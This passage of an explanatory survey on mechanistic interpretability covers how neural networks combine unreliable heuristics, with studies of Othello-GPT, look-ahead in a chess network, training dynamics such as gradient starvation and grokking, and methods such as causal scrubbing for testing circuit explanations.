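Dividing up the cases works only if the rules are reliable on the cases they cover. When rules such as L1N421 are unreliable even on those cases, several rules have to cover the same case so that the correct outputs can outweigh the wrong ones.

Suppose eleven rules each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of the rules are right, which has the probability

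P = Σ C(11, k) · 0.7^k · 0.3^(11−k) ≈ 0.92,

where the sum runs from k = 6 to k = 11 and C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k rules out of eleven. Voting has reduced the error rate from 30% to 8%. With 101 such rules, the majority would be wrong only about once in 80,000 cases.

The result depends on the rules making independent errors. Suppose every rule is wrong on the same tenth of the inputs. To be right 70% of the time overall, each must be right on seven ninths of the remaining inputs, where their errors are still independent. A majority vote of eleven rules is then right 88% of the time, and adding more rules can never raise this above 90%. If the rules are always wrong on the same inputs, the vote is no more accurate than a single rule.

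| Number of rules | Independent errors | Shared blind spot on 10% of inputs | Same errors every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 88% | 70% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 90% | 70% |

A blind spot is easy to miss in testing. The eleven rules would score 98% on a test set that contained none of the inputs on which they all fail. The name circuit in GPT-2 Small has a similar weakness when both names are repeated, because many of its heads depend on the same signal about repetition.

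A majority vote is even more reliable when the rules fail on different inputs than when their errors are independent. If three rules are each wrong on 30% of inputs but never on the same ones, at least two are right on every input, so the majority is always right. Training could in principle produce such combinations, because it adjusts all the components together and can strengthen one where another fails. The later layers that correct L1N421 may be an example.

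Nobody has measured how independent the errors of the Othello rules are. The errors of the 610 pattern neurons are certainly not fully independent, because all the neurons depend on the same representation of the board. If the early layers assign the disc on C4 to the wrong player, every neuron whose pattern includes C4 receives the same wrong input. The components also have unequal influence, because their contributions differ in size.

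### Is there a tidier method that fits in eight layers?

An ordinary program would update the board after every move. To work out which discs a move captures, it needs the owner of each disc before the move, which depends on earlier captures. It therefore has to carry out up to 60 updates in order.

Othello-GPT cannot compute the board by updating it move by move, because it has only eight layers and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, including at earlier moves. If the model finishes the board for move 20 in layer 6, later moves can first use that board in layer 7, which is too late to help layer 6 compute the board for move 21. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board this way would take as many layers as the longest game has moves.

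The model must therefore compute each board from partly finished information about the earlier ones. Rules that are usually right and get corrected later may be close to the best that a transformer of this shape can do. This is only a plausibility argument, since nobody has shown that a tidier method is impossible, but it suggests that the rough rules don't necessarily mean training went wrong.

A related objection is that a sound algorithm can look like a bag of heuristics when it runs in parallel. A program that finds legal moves might loop over the squares and check each direction in turn. If it made all these checks at once, an observer would see hundreds of small local tests and no obvious procedure. The pattern neurons could be such an algorithm. L1N421 fits this description less well, because its test is wrong in some positions, and a loop would apply the same test everywhere on the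 board.

Evidence since 2024 also suggests that single-neuron rules are only part of how the model tracks the discs. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Maar, who found circuits that pass on changes of ownership from one move to the next without following such rules. They also note that the earlier layers seem to spread the representation of the board over many neurons. This is mild evidence against the idea that neurons like L1N421 account for most of the tracking, though it doesn't show that the model has an exact method.

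### Testing whether the model has learned the game

The error rate of 0.01% counts only the model's top choice, but illegal moves can still receive some of the probability. In Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), *From States to Dynamics*, the total probability of illegal moves stayed low for most of the game but rose to 7.1% by move 58. A program that sampled moves from these probabilities would therefore break the rules much more often than one that always took the top choice.

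Errors increase late in the game, when the model often finds the legal moves before it has worked out the whole board. Simpler rules for the endgame may be less reliable, but late positions are also harder to track because they depend on more captures. The evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

A stricter test checks whether a model treats different sequences of moves alike when they lead to the same board with the same player to move, since the legal moves are then the same. Cao and colleagues describe how Vafa and colleagues ran this test on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games treated such sequences alike, but the version trained on real championship games could predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the championship version's moves with other legal ones, it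 produced mostly invalid games.

The championship version was also less accurate on ordinary games. In Li and colleagues' test, its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports similar results. A GPT-2 model trained from scratch on random games had an error rate of 49.2% with the smallest training set and less than 0.1% with the largest. On championship games, its lowest error rate was 5.6%.

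Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since random games are easy to generate in large numbers. Championship games are also less varied. Strong players avoid bad moves, so positions that follow from bad moves are rare in their games. The rules a model learns from these games may all fail together on such positions, in which case voting can't correct the error.

### The heuristics hypothesis

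The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* extends the results on arithmetic and Othello much further. It defines a heuristic as a "local, interpretable, and simple" function that a network learns from its training data. On this view, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers combine their outputs. The author deliberately states the idea in a strong form and expects networks to become much more powerful mainly by learning more heuristics and new ways to combine them.

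Under this definition, a heuristic doesn't have to make mistakes. A neuron that detects legal moves perfectly counts as one, and so would each step of an exact algorithm. The author allows that networks may plan, as long as the planning itself consists of heuristics. Almost any computation can be described as a large enough set of heuristics, which the author acknowledges is the idea's biggest weakness.

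It is easier to test the narrower claim that networks only react to features of the current situation and never work out what will happen next. Chess is a good place to look for a counterexample. A geometric pattern may suggest an attack, but checking whether the attack works often requires considering the opponent's reply.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a search through possible moves with a transformer that suggests which ones to explore. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the transformer without the search. The transformer receives a position, treats each of the 64 squares as a token, and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass.

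Researchers selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that a neural network solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

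One attention head, L12H12, often moves information from the square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing all of the head's other 4,095 connections at once. A probe could read the square of the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

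These results are strong evidence against the claim that the network only reacts to the current position. They don't show that it looks ahead in every position, because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard to solve without looking ahead. Jenner and colleagues also didn't identify the algorithm the network uses. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites studies from 2025 and 2026 that also found planning in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

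Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the chess network's look-ahead extends weakly to the seventh move, counting both players' moves. The look-ahead also takes alternatives into account. When two first moves were about equally good, disrupting information about the later part of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other first move.

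But the network handles different positions differently. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, is more active in longer lines without checkmate. The same patterns recur at different depths, which suggests that the rules apply at different points in a line, but only to certain arrangements of moves. Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The look-ahead may itself consist of specialised components, which would fit the argument in the heuristics essay.

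### When look-ahead finds the right move and loses

Even where look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the network's answer. Sandmann and colleagues applied a version of the logit lens to every layer of the same chess network. They found many puzzles in which an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the final output did not. Using almost the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

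The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and L12H12 carried information from it. Yet in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the winning move, usually a check or a capture, with a quiet one. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles. The late layers also gave more weight to keeping the king safe and limiting the opponent's threats, so Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the solution.

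They tested this by adding a vector to the residual stream at layer 13 that made the network respond less to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that the preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but the vector must do more than remove an override. With the vector, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. Sacrifices are often correct in puzzles, so making the network more aggressive would improve its score even where there was no hidden solution to recover.

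The case resembles the bracket errors in GPT-2 XL, but in the chess network the competing preference is useful in other positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine with its search, the final layer made forgotten puzzles take more search to solve but helped on puzzles the network already got right. They also ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates the network's training data, and it favoured the winning move in 99.4% of them. Training on these positions would have rewarded the right answer, but they probably never occurred in the training games.

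## Why does training produce such mixtures?

Networks contain faulty rules partly because of gaps in the training data, like those that probably misled the chess network. But training can also keep a rule whose exceptions turn up regularly in the data, because it adjusts each component according to how much it helps on average, given what the others already do.

### How a rule that is right 80% of the time survives

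Neural networks learn by gradient descent. Each training step calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the model's errors, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For a language model, the loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token. Training reduces the average loss over many examples.

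The effect on a single component becomes clear if its output is multiplied by an adjustable factor a. The logit of token t is then

z_t = a · s_t + r_t

where s_t is the component's direct contribution and r_t is the sum of all the others. As a increases, the loss falls at the rate

−dL/da = s_right − Σ_t p_t · s_t

This is the component's contribution to the right token minus its average contribution to all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. If only two tokens are plausible, the formula simplifies to

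−dL/da = (1 − p) · (s_right − s_wrong)

The push on the component is this rate averaged over the training data. If the push is positive, training strengthens the component. The first bracket measures how far the whole model still is from certainty, and the second measures how much the component favours the right answer. The formula does not depend on whether the component's rule is sound.

A hypothetical rule favours the right answer by 1 on 80% of examples and the wrong answer by 1 on the other 20%. The table shows how training pushes on this rule at three stages.

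| Stage | Probability of the right answer, ordinary cases | Probability of the right answer, exceptions | Push on the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 50% | 50% | +0.3 |
| Faulty rule at full strength, no other help | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| Sound component added | 99.9% | 99.0% | −0.0015 |

At the start, the push is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, so the rule grows. If no other components help, it stops growing when a reaches about 1.4, because the push from the ordinary cases then equals the opposing push from the exceptions.

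Most of the remaining error now comes from the exceptions. A new component that favours the right answer by 1 on the exceptions alone would receive a push of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while one that did so on every example would receive 0.32. Patches therefore do not inherently receive a stronger push than sound mechanisms. But gradient descent can only strengthen what the network already has in some form. A patch, such as the negation rule for exceptions to word overlap in MNLI, may need only one small change, while a sound mechanism may need several components to develop together.

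Suppose a sound component does develop and favours the right answer by 6 on every example. The push on the faulty rule then turns negative, but it is about 200 times weaker than the push that made the rule grow. It would also stop before removing the rule, when a is about 0.7, half its former value. At that point, the model's slight loss of confidence on the ordinary cases balances the benefit of weakening the rule further.

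Many training procedures add weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. This pull does not depend on the model's errors, so it continues after those errors have almost disappeared. In the example, weight decay would shrink the faulty rule further, but not to zero, because a rule that is right 80% of the time still reduces the average loss a little.

In real training, components share inputs, their outputs change in direction as well as strength, and common training methods rescale the gradients, so the pressure may fade more slowly than the formula suggests.

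### Why a better rule may never develop

The factor 1 − p also weakens the push on rules a network has not yet learned. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". In one experiment, the paper trained a network on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, then tested it on unaltered pictures. Brightness alone was enough to classify every training picture, which largely prevented the network from learning the other features.

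*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated the effect with two classes of points in a plane. When the classes overlapped slightly in horizontal position, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates and learned a curved boundary between them. When a small shift in the points made horizontal position alone just enough to separate the classes, the network used only horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimisation method did not help.

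The researchers also proved a version of this result for a simplified network with two classes and two features that influence each other's learning. In this network, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the final response to the weaker one. Their remedy is to penalise large logits instead of large weights, which stops the strong feature from making the network so confident. With this penalty, the network learned the curved boundary even after the shift.

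Starvation can help if the dominant feature is just as reliable on new data, because ignoring the weaker features can keep the network from fitting noise. The proof does not cover a full-sized language model, since it assumes a very wide network whose output depends almost linearly on its weights.

### Rules that appear early and stay

Nikankin and colleagues studied how arithmetic rules develop in Pythia-6.9B, a full-sized language model whose developers published versions saved during training. They examined 13 of these versions, from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic well, to the final step, 143,000. For each version, they measured what share of the neurons that follow arithmetic rules in the final model already followed the same rules. This share rose gradually over training.

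At each checkpoint, the researchers then compared a circuit containing all of its rule-following neurons with one containing only those shared with the final model. The shared neurons accounted for 79% of the rule-following neurons' total contribution on average. The others contributed less, and the model gradually stopped using them.

This fits the training argument, because the model kept and reinforced most of its useful early rules. The model also depended on such rules at every checkpoint, so it's unlikely that it relied mainly on a different method at first. But the analysis begins when the model could already do arithmetic, so the model may have used and dropped another method before then. The analysis also doesn't test whether later neurons learned to correct the errors of earlier ones.

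In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) followed a small transformer from the start of training and saw a correct method develop alongside a rough one. They trained the model, which has 37.8 million weights, on 17-line programs. Each line except the last gives a variable a digit or the value of an earlier variable, such as "a = 4", "f = a" and "m = f". The last line asks for the value of one variable, which can take up to four steps to trace, and other lines serve as distractions.

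At first the model guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to answer with the number on the first line or, less often, the second. This worked because the programs favoured long chains of variables, which tend to begin near the top. Much later the model learned to trace the chains, and accuracy passed 99.9%.

To see whether the first-line rule had survived, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain and patched the resulting activation into the final token, just after the first layer. When the answer was on line 1, this changed the model's output to the new number more than 80% of the time throughout training. The second-line rule mattered only early on.

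Wu and colleagues conclude that the model built its general method on top of the first-line rule and overrides the rule only where necessary. The patching shows that the model still uses the rule where it gives the right answer. It does not measure how strongly the rule biases the model towards a wrong number on other programs, but the model's high accuracy means that any such bias rarely determines the answer.

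### Shortcuts as building blocks

A component that supports a shortcut can also supply information that a better method needs. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found this in a version of BERT fine-tuned on MNLI. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off early, but its accuracy on some HANS cases where the overlap rule fails started to rise much later. It eventually scored 86.7% on pairs that swap subject and object, while the BERT that McCoy and colleagues tested had scored 0%. Copies of BERT trained from different random starts can have similar scores on MNLI but very different scores on HANS.

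The researchers looked for smaller networks inside the trained model. They froze its weights and searched for sets of attention heads and MLP blocks that could be replaced with their average outputs with little effect on the model's predictions. They ran the search 12 times from different random starts, removing 50% of the components, and another 12 times removing 70%.

The 50% subnetworks all came within about three percentage points of the full model on MNLI but differed greatly on HANS. On cases such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not imply "The actor ran", the subnetworks' accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. One subnetwork did well on these cases and badly on swapped subjects and objects, while another did the reverse. The 70% subnetworks scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the difficult HANS cases.

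Nine of the model's 144 attention heads appeared in all 24 subnetworks. Chance alone would produce almost no such overlap. The same nine also appeared when Bhaskar and colleagues searched a version of the model saved just before it began to improve on HANS. They call these heads the heuristic core. Four of them attend from a word in one sentence to the same word in the other, and others attend to neighbouring words or to the marker between the sentences.

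If these heads only supported the overlap shortcut, removing them should have improved accuracy on HANS. The results were mixed:

| Heads ablated | MNLI | Subject and object swapped | "If" cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| L4H0 | 82.9% | 45.4% | 21.2% |
| L2H5, L3H7 and L4H0 | 80.4% | 3.6% | 20.1% |
| L10H10 | 81.5% | 84.7% | 41.1% |

Ablating L4H0 hardly affected the model's performance on MNLI but lowered its score on swapped sentences by 41 percentage points. Ablating L2H5 and L3H7 as well removed almost all of its ability to handle swapped sentences.

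Matching repeated words can serve both the shortcut and the correct method. To distinguish "The doctor advised the president" from "The president advised the doctor", a model has to match each noun with its copy and then compare their roles. The shortcut skips the comparison and treats the matches as evidence of entailment. The heads that find the matches work correctly in both cases, and the shortcut's error comes from how later components use the result. Bhaskar and colleagues likewise conclude that the model generalised by adding heads that depend on the core.

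Removing L10H10, by contrast, improved accuracy on the "if" cases by 8 points, so some heads in the core may support the shortcut more than the correction. Ablation cannot fully separate these roles, since later heads that learned to rely on a component may fail without it even if another component could have supplied the same information.

The finding extends to other tasks and models, with some differences. When BERT was trained to judge whether two questions are paraphrases, it had a core of eight heads, five of which were also in the MNLI core. GPT-2 generalised poorly to HANS, and when its core heads were ablated one at a time, removing some raised accuracy on the "if" cases and removing others lowered it.

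### When training replaces its first solution

Small networks can also abandon their first solution almost entirely. This happens in grokking, where a network fits its training data early and generalises to new data only after much more training. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7.

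They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs remained low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%. By the end it was using a version of the Clock method with five dials, and it scored each possible answer c by

Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes five values that the network settled on during training. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, while for other values of c the terms largely cancel out.

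Because the researchers knew the method, they could track the network's progress in learning it. At each stage of training, they removed the five dial frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised these pairs and did not depend on the frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it depended on them more and more, although its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed most of the memorised solution, and accuracy on new pairs jumped.

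This outcome depended on regularisation, the amount of data and the task. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network did not grok, and with less weight decay it took much longer. With enough data, the network learned to handle new pairs at the same time as the training pairs. The task has an exact method that fits in one layer and needs less total weight than memorising thousands of answers, so weight decay favoured that method.

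A shortcut may need less weight than memorising, because a few heads that respond to word overlap can handle any number of sentence pairs, while memorising takes more weight with each new example. A sound method for judging entailment could easily need more weight than the shortcut, in which case weight decay would favour the shortcut.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether BERT's late improvement followed the same course as grokking. As accuracy on HANS rose, the smallest subnetwork that matched the full model on HANS grew sharply, while the smallest one that matched it on MNLI stayed about the same size. The HANS subnetwork should have shrunk if a compact general method had replaced a larger, cruder one, so BERT was adding components to its first solution instead.

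Even the network that grokked kept some leftovers. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies from its output, the loss fell by 70%. The leftovers were therefore slightly harmful, but the loss was already too small to create much pressure to remove them.

Networks trained on modular addition don't always learn the same method either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts how changing the training settings produced a different circuit, known as Pizza, and how simpler networks without attention used many more frequencies than transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some frequencies an advantage. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests designs that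 restrict a network's freedom to memorise, on the theory that the network should then skip the memorising phase.

### Shallow substitutes for step-by-step work

A network's design also limits which methods training can find. Othello-GPT, for example, has too few layers to update its board move by move. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied this limit for a broad class of tasks in which a system moves through a finite number of states:

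q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Here q_t is the state after step t, σ_t is the input at that step, and δ is a fixed rule that gives the next state. A light switch is a simple example, with two states and two inputs, "flip" and "do nothing". The obvious way to find its state after 100 inputs is to apply the rule 100 times, but a transformer with a few layers cannot do this in one pass.

Liu and colleagues proved that shallower methods always exist. A transformer can combine the effects of neighbouring inputs in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 100 inputs need only about seven rounds. Many tasks need even fewer layers. For the light switch, one layer can count the flips and check whether the total is even. The researchers call these methods "shortcuts", but they are not faulty rules, because in principle they are exact for any sequence up to a chosen length.

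The trained models were less reliable than the proofs show is possible. On 19 tasks of this kind, with sequences of 100 inputs, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences like those in training. But on the light-switch task, accuracy fell when the researchers changed how often flips occurred. Accuracy also depended on the number of flips, which suggests that the model had learned to tell even totals from odd ones only for totals it had seen often.

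Very high and very low totals are rare in such data. If each of 100 inputs has an even chance of being a flip, about 99.8% of sequences contain between 35 and 65 flips. Sequences with 20 or 80 flips therefore contribute almost nothing to the average loss, so training does little to correct errors on them. A sequential method would not have this weakness, because it only tracks whether the light is on or off.

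Accuracy also dropped on longer sequences. Varying the positions of the inputs during training helped but did not solve the problem. Training the transformer to write down the state after each input, with a bias towards attending to recent tokens, did solve it. The model could then work step by step, and it remained accurate on longer sequences and with unusual numbers of flips. An older kind of network that updates its state after every input also remained accurate in these cases, without any special training. Working sequentially is slower, however, because the number of steps grows with the length of the input.

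### Do longer training and larger models remove faulty rules?

Longer training removed the memorised answers in modular addition and the second-line rule in Wu and colleagues' model, but not that model's first-line rule. With longer training, BERT improved greatly on some kinds of HANS cases but never improved on others. GPT-2 became slightly worse late in training on some cases where the premise does imply the hypothesis. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that language models may overfit to simple strategies they learn early, but leave open whether regularisation would help.

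More extensive pretraining seems to improve a model's answers more than it simplifies its components. RoBERTa is about the same size as BERT but was pretrained much more extensively. In Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa scored 99.4% on swapped subjects and objects, and 83.1% on the "if" cases that BERT mostly failed. Yet a core of 11 heads appeared in every RoBERTa subnetwork, including those from before the model generalised, and RoBERTa still depended on most of the surface patterns in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests.

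Making a model larger could help by adding layers, which allow longer computations, and by giving it room for more corrections. Liu and colleagues found that more complex tasks did need deeper networks. But a larger model also has room to keep its old rules, so it can give better answers while still containing faulty components. In the bracket study, the number of heads that passed more than one sub-task did not rise steadily with model size.

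Bhaskar and colleagues warn that models with 7 billion or more weights may generalise differently from BERT. For arithmetic, at least, Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-70B relies on the same kinds of rules as Llama3-8B, so a model of this size is unlikely to have replaced its rules with a single procedure. The larger model's rules may still fail less often, though.

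## How can a faulty rule in a component be found?

Because a good test score can hide a faulty rule, a researcher has to examine individual components, on inputs chosen to make the rule fail. The studies described so far did this in different ways, but their methods fit together into one procedure:

1. Define the task, the full range of inputs it covers and the rival answers.
2. Divide the inputs into families, including some on which a suspected shortcut and the right answer disagree.
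3. Score the component on each family separately.
4. State the rule the component seems to follow, precisely enough that it could turn out to be wrong.
5. Use the rule to predict failures on new kinds of input.
6. Intervene on the component to check that it follows the rule and affects the model's answer.

### The procedure applied to one head

This invented example concerns an attention head in a model that writes Python, where the task is to close a list of numbers. A flat list such as "[4, 7, 2" needs "]", and a nested list such as "4, 7, 2" needs "". The range of inputs covers lists of up to 100 tokens, including any comments above them.

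Nested lists usually contain more opening brackets than flat ones, so a head could do well by responding to opening brackets anywhere in the text. The researcher can test for this shortcut with a family of flat lists that have a stray opening bracket in a comment, and can use a family of long nested lists to test whether length matters. Each new family should differ from an ordinary one in only one way, so that the cause of any failure is clear.

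The researcher then checks whether the head's direct contribution is greater for "]" or "]]". The table shows a typical prompt from each family.

| Family | Opening brackets | Tokens | Share of tokens | Head favours | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flat list | 1 | 20 | 5% | ] | ] |
| Ordinary nested list | 2 | 20 | 10% | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list, stray bracket in comment | 2 | 20 | 10% | ]] | ] |
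| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 5% | ] | ]] |

If 90% of the test prompts are ordinary lists, the head averages 90% accuracy even though it is always wrong on two of the four families.

These scores also narrow down the rule. The head seems to divide the number of opening brackets by the number of tokens and favour "]]" when the result exceeds a threshold between 5% and 10%. If it kept track of unclosed brackets, it would have been right on all four families, and if it only counted opening brackets, it would have been right on the long nested lists.

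If the head relies on the share of opening brackets in the text, it should also fail on a flat list of only ten tokens, where one opening bracket makes up 10% of the text. Adding a comment with two stray opening brackets to a long nested list should correct the head's error, because four opening brackets in 40 tokens also make 10%. That result would be strong evidence for the rule, since few other rules imply that a misleading comment would help.

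The last step needs two interventions. To test why the head fails on the flat list with a comment, the researcher replaces only what the head reads at the stray bracket with what it would read from an ordinary word. If the explanation is right, the head should then favour "]". To test whether the head contributes to the model's mistakes, the researcher ablates it on the same prompts. If the model switches from "]]" to "]", the head was contributing to the error. If the model already chose "]" before the ablation, the head's rule is still faulty, but other components outweigh it.

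### Maps and paired prompts

Activation maps, like those of the arithmetic neurons, are useful when a researcher suspects that two quantities matter. If the horizontal axis showed the number of tokens and the vertical axis showed the number of opening brackets, the boundary between "]" and "]]" would be a sloping line for the invented head and a horizontal line for a head that counted brackets.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used such maps to study how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. They mapped features, which are recurring patterns in a model's activations that a separate network learns to pick out. The axes were the length of the next word and the number of characters left on the line. Some features responded only if the word was too long to fit, and others only if it just barely fitted. The researchers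 could not tell many of the features apart by reading passages that activated them, and the features' roles became clear only when they varied these quantities systematically.

A map of a component's responses can't show the effect of a variable that isn't on one of its axes. It also shows only when the component responds, so researchers still have to intervene on the component to learn how the model uses the response.

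A proposed rule needs checking both for responses it doesn't predict and for predicted responses that don't occur. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a feature in a two-layer model. The feature seemed to respond when earlier text suggested "board" as the next token, for example when "black" appeared again after "blackboard". Strong responses fitted this rule well. In a million tokens, the researchers also found 68 places that fitted the rule but did not activate the feature. The rule was too broad, since "board" was clearly the wrong prediction at those places, often because the text gave a stronger reason to expect another word.

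Counterfactual prompts come in pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether a list is flat or nested. Patching activations from one prompt into the other shows which components carry the difference. But patching does nothing where the two prompts produce the same activations, so it can miss components that both prompts need. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* gives the example of a model that must remember whether a variable is a set or a string. If both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, patching misses the components that copy the name. Similarly, if both prompts in each pair had the same length, patching would not reveal that the invented head depends on length.

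### Causal scrubbing

These tools test one part of an explanation at a time. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a way to test a complete explanation by simultaneously making every replacement the explanation allows.

The researcher draws two diagrams. One represents the model's computation, with arrows showing which components feed into which. The other represents the explanation, in which each step computes a property of the input, such as "the number of unclosed brackets". The researcher then matches each step of the explanation to a different part of the model, so that every arrow in the explanation corresponds to an arrow in the model.

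The test picks an input x from a dataset D and works backwards from the model's output. At each component, it treats the incoming activations in one of two ways:

- If the explanation matches an activation to a step n, the test picks a random input x′ from D for which n(x′) = n(x). It recomputes the activation for x′, applying the same procedure to everything that feeds into it.
- If the explanation gives an activation no role, the test replaces it with the activation from any random input in D.

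If the explanation is right, none of this should affect the behaviour. A common score is the share of performance recovered:

recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

where L_model is the model's normal loss, L_scrubbed its loss after the replacements, and L_random its loss when the labels are shuffled.

Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In the proposed explanation, two heads check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of both kinds. This check alone is a heuristic, because "())(()" passes it but is unbalanced. A third head covers such cases by checking the nesting depth throughout the string.

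When the explanation also specified how the two heads get their information, it recovered 88% of performance. When it specified this for the third head instead, it recovered 84%, and when it specified this for all three, 72%. More detailed explanations tend to score lower because they allow more replacements. The test of the most detailed one combined activations from up to 51 strings in a single run.

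The researchers also used the method to improve an account of induction heads in a two-layer language model. A simple version, in which these heads match a single earlier token, recovered only 35%. Letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens, along with some other changes, raised this to 86%. It is less clear how good such a score is, and one of the method's developers later wrote that they had thought they knew how to interpret the numbers but were "pretty confused".

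Causal scrubbing could test the claim that the invented head tracks unclosed brackets. An ordinary flat list and one with a stray bracket in a comment each have one unclosed bracket, so the method can swap the head's output between them. The swap changes the head's choice on both prompts, which disproves the claim. But it corrects the head on one prompt and makes it wrong on the other, so average accuracy might not change. To catch a faulty rule, the researcher should therefore compare the outputs before and after scrubbing on each prompt, as well as the average loss.

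The results of causal scrubbing also depend on the dataset. If it contained only ordinary lists of equal length, the number of unclosed brackets and the share of opening brackets would always rise together, so the two rules would allow exactly the same swaps and causal scrubbing could not tell them apart. The standard version also requires exact matches, so it is awkward to use with continuous quantities.

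Redwood Research describes another weakness that is especially relevant to faulty rules. Suppose a model uses a heuristic and has other components that suppress it when it doesn't apply. Those components only do harm on inputs where the heuristic works, so an explanation that leaves them out may score too high, which hides that it is incomplete. The researchers suggest letting an adversary add details to the explanation wherever this changes the result most.

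### Searching for the worst cases

An average can hide a small group of inputs on which an explanation fails completely. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such inputs for three published circuits. Two are in GPT-2 Small. One of these is the name circuit, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year. The third circuit, in a four-layer model without MLP blocks, supplies the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

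For each task, they paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 others, making a million pairs. They ran the circuit on the first prompt of each pair, using activations from the other prompt for everything outside the circuit. They then measured how far the circuit's probabilities C differed from the full model's probabilities M:

D(M ‖ C) = Σ_w M(w) · log(M(w) / C(w))

where w runs over the vocabulary. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model is almost certain of one word, a value of 14.6 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of about one in two million.

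Earlier tests of these circuits had used closely matched pairs, such as sentences that differed only in the names. The researchers tried both kinds of pairing:

| Circuit | Any pair: average | Any pair: worst | Matched pairs: average | Matched pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Function parameters | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

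Matching the pairs makes all three circuits look much better on average. But the name circuit's worst case is still more than 15 standard deviations above its average, even though the prompts look harmless. For example, after a sentence in which Jacob gives a necklace, the model correctly answers "Stephen", while the circuit answers "Jacob".

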